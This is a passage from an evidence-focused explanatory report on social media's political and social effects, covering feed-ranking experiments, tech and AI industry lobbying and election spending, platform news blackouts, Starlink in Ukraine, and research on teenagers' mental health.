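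Political advertising, which many people blamed after 2016, was no better an explanation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a study from the same project, removed political ads from users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

### What X's feed does

Experiments like these usually need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did without it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that rearranged X's feed as it loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support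 for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four.

After three ordinary days, the extension spent a week pushing flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift with roughly three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. But the estimates are imprecise. The warming could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 4 degrees, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the next day.

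Showing participants fewer hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on how much they used X. If that held for all users, X could reduce hostility at little commercial cost, and not doing so would be hard to defend. But participants who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That gap may be due to chance, or it may be a real loss that the study was too small to detect reliably.

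In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the feed that X actually ran, rather than one reranked by hand-picked features to show what a feed could do. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

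Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users to the right on current issues. Among former chronological users, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across a combined set of political questions, the shift was about 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change in either direction.

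Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and the accounts people followed help to explain why. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts after switching the algorithm off, because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. The 2020 experiments on Facebook may have missed an effect for the same reason, since nearly all the participants had already used a ranked feed for years.

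I would be too quick, however, to treat the X result as a correction of the Facebook ones.

The finding about turning on X's algorithmic feed comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed, and they may react differently from people who never changed the setting. Republicans and independents accounted for nearly all of the shift. X is also an unusually political platform, and its owner can change the feed at any time.

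Elon Musk had owned Twitter for less than a year when the experiment began. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners, so the tilt did not begin with Musk. Owners' deliberate use of their platforms is a separate matter.

### A banner that raised turnout

On the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a banner at the top of the feed for about 60 million adult Americans. It reminded them to vote, linked to polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed photographs of friends who had clicked it. One group of about 600,000 saw the banner without the photographs, and another of similar size saw no banner. Robert Bond and colleagues, some of them Facebook employees, described the test in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*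 (2012).

The researchers checked public voting records for about 6 million users. People who saw their friends' faces were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no banner, while the banner without faces made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the test in the 2012 presidential election. They matched 14.5 million users who received the messages to voting records from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. Receiving the messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, and each close friend who got the banner raised a person's chance of voting by another 0.1 points. With about five close friends per person, the national totals were:

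direct: 0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 90,000 votes

through friends: 0.001 × 5 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 180,000 votes

Higher turnout is normally good for democracy, and Facebook chose the recipients at random, so the selection should not have favored either party. The worry is that a company could instead prompt only one party's supporters, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain has called "digital gerrymandering". If Facebook had shown the banner only to 2 million users in one state whom it believed to be Democrats, the 2012 rate implies about 4,800 extra voters directly, and more through friends, though some of the friends would be Republicans. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

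Neither experiment shows that a company has done it. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) adds that platforms could also favour a candidate by filtering or reordering what people see. Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this, because each user sees only their own screen. An inspector would need the company's records of who received which message.

### What a short experiment can miss

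Two thirds of the estimated votes in 2012 came through friends. Most feed experiments aren't built to detect effects of that kind, because they compare individuals who live in the same society. In simplified form, a person's political hostility might depend on:

hostility = *a* × her own feed + *b* × everyone else's feeds + other causes

An experiment can estimate *a* by changing her feed. Everyone else's feeds stay the same, so *b* affects the treatment and control groups equally and drops out of the comparison.

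Experiments that change some voters' feeds can miss a platform's effect on a whole community. For example, a county commissioner might get forty likes for posts about drainage but four thousand for calling her opponent a traitor. If that response leads her to repeat the attack, first online and then in leaflets and on local radio, it can reach both voters whose feeds researchers have cleaned up and voters in the control group. The two groups could then report the same level of hostility even if the platform had made the whole county angrier.

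Nyhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their three-month study could not capture the effects of years on Facebook. Participants may have formed their opinions and chosen whom to follow long before it began.

None of this is evidence that *b* is large, or even harmful. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve rich democracies over four decades in *Cross-country trends in affective polarization* (2024). Hostility between parties rose fastest in the United States, and it fell in several countries where people took up the internet just as eagerly. Social media therefore can't be a sufficient cause of rising hostility, though it could still have made matters worse in America, where partisan television and a two-party system may have strengthened its effect.

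### Established democracies and autocracies

Most of these experiments took place in a single, atypical country. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed evidence from more countries in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023), which covers 496 articles. Studies often linked digital media to higher political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and emerging democracies. They also linked it to lower trust in institutions, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies.

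One likely reason is that social networks add more new information where the state controls television, and may even carry the only report of a stolen election. They add less in countries that already have a free press, and may draw readers away from better sources. Most of the reviewed studies were correlational, though, and counting studies doesn't measure the size of an effect.

Lower trust isn't always bad either. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya followed the spread of mobile internet across 116 countries. As coverage arrived, approval of governments fell, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell partly because people learned about real corruption. In Europe, the expansion also helped populist parties. Because the study compares whole regions, it can detect effects that spread from person to person,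 which the feed experiments cannot.

VKontakte, the Russian network that increased hate crime in already nationalist cities, also helped people protest against electoral fraud in 2011. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova found in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020) that protests were more likely and larger in cities where the network had become popular early. VKontakte's founder, Pavel Durov, later said that he had refused to give Russia's security service data on the organizers of protests in Ukraine. In 2014 he lost control of the company to owners on better terms with the Kremlin.

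## How have the companies used their wealth and reach to influence governments?

A state prevailed over VKontakte, but in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia, the companies have more often tried to influence the state. They lobby officials, pay for election campaigns and withdraw services that people rely on. In a few cases, an owner has also had influence without having to ask anyone for it, because he controlled something such as a satellite network or a news feed.

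### Lobbying

US law makes companies disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, the most of any big technology company. Meta's revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion, so it took in $5.9 million about every twelve minutes.

Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The AI developers started lobbying later, but their spending is growing faster. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 61% more than a year earlier. Issue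 One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations, or roughly $80 million a year at that rate.

In the EU, companies declare their own lobbying spending in a public register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, added up the entries in 2025 and got a total of €151 million a year for the digital industry, up from €113 million two years before. Meta was again the biggest spender, at about €10 million. The European total covers hundreds of companies and associations, so it isn't comparable with Issue One's.

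The effect of this spending is harder to establish. In January 2022 a US Senate committee voted 16–6 for a bill to stop the largest platforms favouring their own products over competitors'. The companies lobbied hard against it, and it never reached a vote of the full Senate. But some Democrats also feared that it would hamper content moderation, and little time was left in the session. The evidence of influence is clearer in a European case. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a "high-risk system". The draft AI Act that the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got wording it had asked for, but Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, and some legislators may have agreed with it on the merits.

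The industry's largest recent campaign in Washington has mostly failed. Many AI companies and investors want one federal law that would override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive argued against it in public. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to add a similar measure to a defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump, whose AI adviser David Sacks was a technology investor, signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal any state law, but it gave supporters of the ban some of what they had failed to get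 from Congress.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to a tracker that Sataua (2026) cites in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

The best-known network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and whose non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. So the fight over regulating AI was partly between owners of competing AI companies.

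The side calling for regulation spent more. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million from the industry-friendly groups and $44.4 million from those that want stricter rules, some of which drew on teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors rather than on any AI company. (Her total is a little below $79 million because she used a different tracker.)

The two networks' biggest clash came in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

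In November, Leading the Future's candidates lost three close races. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where the network and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The network backed the winner in one fairly close race, the Florida congressman Jared Moskowitz.

Party explains these results better than money does. The three losers were Republicans and Moskowitz is a Democrat, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First gave to both parties, and the Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. Two other groups that favour regulation, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them in November, and all ten lost. Most of those were also Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that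 of the Democratic wave. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 of those measures.

Win rates are a poor guide to influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political network. Fairshake's spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%, but by White's count its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Spending small sums on certain winners still buys goodwill, and spending large sums against one opponent frightens others. Fairshake had claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, but he won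 in 2026 despite the $64 million the industry spent to keep him out.

Political spending records don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of such spending, and they have other gaps. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, more than twice what the trackers show going to particular races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

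The companies also spend in their own names on elections where the laws are being written. Google, Meta and other technology interests put tens of millions of dollars into California races in 2026, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

### Turning off the news

Australia's government proposed a law in 2020 to make Google and Facebook bargain with news publishers over payment, with an arbitrator to set the price if they couldn't agree. On 18 February 2021, with the bill close to passing, Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. It also blanked the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services, which it called a mistake. The Wall Street Journal later reported that whistleblowers had described the removal of those pages as a deliberate bargaining tactic, which the company denied.

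The measurement firm Nielsen recorded about 16% fewer visits to news sites that day than on the previous six Thursdays. Within a week, the government offered amendments requiring a minister to consider a platform's voluntary deals with publishers, and to give a month's notice, before applying the law to it. Facebook restored the news, parliament passed the amended law, and Facebook and Google signed deals that the competition regulator's chairman valued at more than A$200 million a year. Both sides could claim success until 2024, when Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

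Canada passed a similar law in June 2023 and did not give way. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram that August and has kept it off since. In the first weeks of the ban, wildfires forced thousands of people from their homes, and they could not share news reports about the fires on either app.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects of the ban in its first year. Canadian news outlets lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. They didn't make up the loss on other platforms, so their engagement across all social media fell by 43%. Nearly a third of local outlets stopped posting on social media. The group estimated that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news items a day on the two apps, and only 22% of them knew about the ban. Engagement is a rough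 measure of news use, since people read many stories without liking or sharing them, but a loss this large is hard to explain without a real fall in news use.

Meta argued that publishers posted their links voluntarily and gained readers from them, and a business may normally decline to stock something too expensive. Meta had bargaining power because the block did it little harm. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Canadians were using Facebook about as much as before.

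### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, it became the Ukrainian army's main means of communication at the front. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they had no connection there. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that SpaceX had never enabled Starlink around Crimea and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to do so. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

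A second episode, later that month, is more serious if the reporting is right. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down over parts of southern Ukraine, including areas that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian officer said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

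Musk had some reason to fear escalation, and officials in Washington partly shared his fear. But governments usually decide how far an army may attack. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Campaign Legal Center notes, so Musk controls both the satellite network and a developer of frontier AI.

### Did X boost its owner's posts?

In February 2023, a post by Musk about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. The technology newsletter Platformer, relying on internal sources and documents, reported that about 80 people at Twitter then worked on the problem and that engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Many users found their feeds full of his posts. Platformer's report is the best evidence of deliberate boosting, but it concerns only one episode, and engineers later reduced the multiplier, according to Platformer.

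The evidence that X favoured Musk's posts during the 2024 election is statistical. The Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic tested for a sudden change in how much attention his posts received and found one around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. Afterwards his posts averaged 138% more views and 238% more reposts, a bigger rise than for the other prominent accounts they compared. But a gunman also shot at Trump that day, and a famous man's endorsement would attract readers under any ranking system. Graham and Andrejevic couldn't see X's ranking code, and when X published its newer code, it left out the weights that would help to show whether it had boosted Musk's posts.

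### Where advocacy ends

Lobbying is lawful, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Campaign Legal Center itself points out that oil and drug companies have done the same for decades. Legislators writing rules for ranking systems or AI models also need to hear from the people who build them. Those people disagree with one another, and POGO reports that some of the companies favour more oversight.

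Companies have also used their strength to protect users from governments. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the same tool could open other people's phones. The FBI dropped the case the next month after an outside firm broke into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether Apple could be forced to help. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain rather than build a way in for the authorities. Privacy helps sell iPhones, and Apple was withdrawing a service, as Meta did when it blocked news, but many of the people who objected to Meta's blocks approved of Apple's decision.

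A better test of a company's influence than whether it defied a government is what the public's representatives can do if they disagree. Apple defied the FBI, but it made its case in open court, where the FBI could answer it and an appeal court could have ruled against it. Musk answered to nobody when he decided where Starlink would work. Representatives can still vote against companies that lobby and fund campaigns, as 99 senators did, although secret money and unspoken threats make that harder. Canada's parliament could keep its online news law, but Meta responded by blocking news in the country, which hurt publishers and readers. Ukraine's army had no other network to switch to. If X does promote its owner's posts, nobody outside the company can be sure of it, so voters can hardly object.

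A government can come to depend on a company in this way even if the company spends nothing on lobbying, and it can reduce that dependence without taking the company over. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the US government some say over terms that Musk had largely decided until then.

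## Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

Governments have confronted the companies more readily over children than over news or satellites. On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Britain announced similar plans in June 2026. Supporters of these laws point to a real decline in young people's emotional state. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) cites an index of it that fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 36th percentile. Social media spread over the same years, and researchers disagree about how much of the fall it caused.

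### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

A correlation between social media use and depression can exaggerate the effect of the apps or conceal it. A girl who falls out with her friends may sleep badly, stop going to netball and spend her evenings on TikTok. A survey would then count her as a heavy user with depressive symptoms, although the misery came first. Another teenager may both scroll a lot and feel low because his mother is ill. A popular boy may be happy and spend all evening on Instagram arranging football matches, and cases like his could hide harm that the app does to others. Allcott and colleagues had both ordinary survey data and a randomized experiment, and found that the usual correlational methods erred in unpredictable directions.

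Researchers dispute even the size of the correlation. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, used surveys of more than 350,000 American and British teenagers. The results of such analyses depend on which questions are used to measure well-being and what is adjusted for, so Orben and Przybylski ran many thousands of combinations and examined the full range of results. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Its negative association with well-being was only slightly stronger than that of eating potatoes. As the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out, knowing a teenager's screen time would therefore hardly help to predict how she felt.

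Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that this average combined social media with other screen use, and girls with boys. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the original study measured only how long teenagers used technology, so it counted homework in the afternoon the same as scrolling at ten at night.

Newer work gives the reply some support. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed 1,195 Melbourne children with yearly surveys. Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour, by about 6 in every 100. For girls aged 12 and 13 the gap was about 11 in 100, though it could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 19. The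 study found no clear pattern for self-harm. The researchers adjusted for earlier depression, bullying, sleep and parental support, which partly deals with the case of the girl who fell out with her friends, but not if the quarrel happened between two surveys.

Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, questioned 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 just before the ban. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms, and age at first use accounted for about 5% of the variation in anxiety, over ten times the Oxford figure. But the study questioned them only once, and parents who let an eight-year-old use TikTok may differ from other parents in many ways.

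### When Facebook came to college

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staged rollout as a natural experiment, matching Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey.

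Their method, difference-in-differences, is easiest to follow with two invented colleges. Facebook reaches Alder College in autumn 2004, while Birch College has to wait another year. Over that year the share of students in poor mental health rises from 20% to 24% at Alder and from 22% to 23% at Birch. The estimate is then:

effect = (24 − 20) − (23 − 22) = 3 percentage points

As in the study of attacks on refugees in German towns, this removes the effects of lasting differences between places and of changes that happened everywhere at the time. The remaining 3 points are Facebook's effect only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without it. That assumption fails if, for example, life at Alder was already getting more stressful. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also allowed for steady trends that differed between colleges, and separately compared students at the same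 college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time.

"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' scores on an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm was greater among students who had more reason to feel left out, such as those living off campus. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Both findings fit the idea that students felt worse because they compared themselves with others.

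Because whole colleges got Facebook at once, the estimate includes the effects of friends' use, which experiments on individuals miss, as well as those of a student's own use. But the students were mostly young adults, and Facebook had no news feed in 2004, so engagement-based ranking can't have caused this harm. The study also can't measure the effects ranking has had since.

### Paying people to stay away

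*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), the 2018 deactivation study that found a fall in political polarization, also measured well-being. The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and randomly assigned those willing to leave for four weeks in exchange for less than $102 either to deactivate their accounts or to keep them. Deactivating freed about an hour a day and improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, far less than the team would have estimated from correlations in the same data. About 80% of those who left agreed that it had been good for them.

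The larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Six weeks without Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.041. The control groups also left for one week, so these figures measure the effect of five extra weeks away. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. It came mainly from women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and unplanned comparisons are more likely to turn up differences by chance. Nobody under 18 took part. People who left Instagram also spent all of that time in other apps instead, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of using their phones less.

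Trials with younger people are much smaller. Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes per platform per day (*No More FOMO*, 2018). After three weeks, these students reported less loneliness and depression than the control group. Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield found similar benefits from cutting back to an hour a day in a trial of 220 Canadians aged 17 to 25 who already had symptoms of anxiety or depression.

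Randomized evidence on children is rarer still. In a 2024 Danish trial of 89 families, Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues assigned some of the families to cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person. After two weeks, the children's emotional and behavioural difficulties had fallen by about half a standard deviation. But the families cut back on television and games as well as social media, and the parents who rated the children knew which group they were in.

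That last problem affects nearly all these trials, because participants know whether they have quit Instagram. It is worse in studies without a control group, such as *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, in which young adults chose whether to give up five platforms for a week. People who volunteer for a detox probably expect it to help, and some of them would have felt better the next week anyway.

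### How to add up the trials

A meta-analysis combines several trials into one weighted average, usually giving more precise trials more weight:

pooled effect = (w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media use and mental health and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations (SD), which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed experiments lasting weeks with others lasting a day or less. Heavy users who stop may feel worse at first, as smokers do. If a three-week trial finds an improvement of 0.20 SD and a one-day trial finds a worsening of 0.10 SD, weighting them equally gives an average improvement of 0.05 SD, which matches neither result.

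Haidt and Rausch found more benefit in the longer trials. The objection is reasonable, but they divided the trials after seeing the results, and the longer trials also differed in who took part and what participants gave up. Other reviewers have also reached different conclusions. In 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten studies of complete abstinence and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis whose title states its conclusion, separates trials of abstinence from trials of limited use. It cites an earlier review in which five of seven trials reduced symptoms of depression.

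Ferguson's average effect is nearly the same as the effects in the 2018 experiment and the college study. So the two sides disagree partly over whether an effect of about 0.09 SD is real, and partly over whether it is large enough to matter.

### What a small average can mean

An effect of 0.085 SD would move a typical student from the 50th percentile of distress to the 53rd. She would hardly notice, but the same shift across a large population would add many cases of depression. Suppose that the distress scores of 100,000 students follow a bell curve and that the worst 25% count as depressed, the starting share that Braghieri and colleagues used. The cut-off is then 0.67 SD above the average. If social media makes everyone's score 0.085 SD worse, the cut-off is 0.59 SD above the new average and 27.8% of students are beyond it, which is about 2,800 more depressed students.

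Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Extra students beyond the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets worse by 0.085 SD | 2,800 |
| Everyone gets worse by 0.041 SD, as in the Instagram experiment | 1,300 |
| Everyone gets worse by 0.085 SD, but only 10% start beyond the cut-off | 1,600 |
| Only the heaviest-using tenth get worse, by 0.85 SD each | 3,200 |

Braghieri and colleagues calibrated their result against a clinical questionnaire instead of a bell curve and estimated a rise of 2 percentage points, or 2,000 students. The conversion method alone can therefore change the estimate by 800 students.

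If all the harm falls on the tenth of students who use social media most, the average effect is still 0.085 SD, but almost a third of those 10,000 students become depressed. We can't tell from the average whether this is happening or everyone is harmed slightly. We also can't use it to rule out grave harm to a particular plaintiff, which is closer to what courts had to consider in 2026.

If 40,000 of the students used social media for more than two hours a day and all cut back to less than one, the Melbourne figures would imply about 2,500 fewer students with high depressive symptoms. The most important assumption behind this estimate is that social media use causes the symptoms. The reduction could be zero if unhappiness leads students to use social media heavily.

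### Haidt and his critics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case against the platforms in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015 smartphones replaced play and time with friends, and that teenagers slept less and found it harder to concentrate. Depression and self-harm rose sharply from around 2012 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, especially among girls.

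Haidt also has a good reason to think the trials understate the damage. A girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends, who are still online. If her whole class quit, she would have people to see. His remedies are therefore collective: no smartphones before 14, no phones during the school day and legal limits on social media (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*).

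Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, including her, had looked for large effects and had found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that studies following teenagers over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. She listed other possible causes of the decline in American teenagers' mental health, including guns, discrimination, the opioid epidemic and economic hardship. She considers it harmful to blame social media mistakenly, because doing so draws attention away from help that children need.

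Some of the recorded rise may also come from better records. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found in New Jersey hospital data that new screening of teenage girls and new coding rules explained much of the increase in visits linked to suicidal thoughts.

Haidt answers that guns and opioids can't explain a similar rise in countries with little of either, and that the American economy was recovering as depression increased. Coding rules for suicidal thoughts also don't explain the rise in suicides. These are good answers to rival explanations, but they don't establish that social media was responsible, because video games and new ways of talking about mental illness spread across the same countries at the same time. In Meta's internal studies, some girls blamed Instagram for how they felt about their bodies, but people can be wrong about the causes of their own moods.

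The evidence best supports a small average harm, probably larger for some girls and heavy users. It doesn't show that social media explains most of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Even Braghieri and colleagues, whose study is among the strongest on Haidt's side, calculated that Facebook accounted for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, and their calculation relied on strong assumptions.

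A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. The committee also thought that social media could harm some teenagers and help others. The US Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to say that social media was safe enough for children, according to *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The two conclusions are compatible, and which one people cite may depend on whether they want proof of harm before restricting a product or proof of safety before giving it to a twelve-year-old.

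### The first results from Australia

Australia's ban is supposed to remove a whole age group at once, so it could test Haidt's argument about quitting together, but most of the age group still uses the platforms. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, before the ban and again three months into it. Its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using at least one restricted platform fell only from about 86% to 81%. The law doesn't stop children from watching without an account. Half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

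Sleep, self-esteem, well-being and psychological distress did not change. About two thirds of the children said the ban had made no difference to them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. The share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, who should be alike except that the ban covers only the younger ones. Among 408 participants, they found no clear jump in use at the age limit. But they had designed the study to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. In the raw figures, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the ban may have had some effect.

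Later figures look similar. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. The 105 who had kept or created an account reported about as much daily use as a different group had in 2024. The Family Online Safety Institute (2026) found that most parents and children believed the ban had been good for children's mental health, but this finding does not measure children's health.

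The results so far are evidence of how well the ban is enforced, but they reveal little about whether social media harms teenagers. Doctors would likewise learn little about a drug from a trial in which four fifths of the patients kept taking it when they were supposed to stop. eSafety plans further surveys up to two years after the ban began, and these will be more informative if the platforms start checking ages properly.

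### Harms that need no average

In March 2022 Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, began exchanging messages on Instagram with someone he believed was a girl. The account belonged to extortionists in Nigeria. They persuaded him to send a nude photograph, demanded money and threatened to send the picture to his friends and family. He killed himself within hours. Two brothers pleaded guilty and each received a prison sentence of 17 and a half years.

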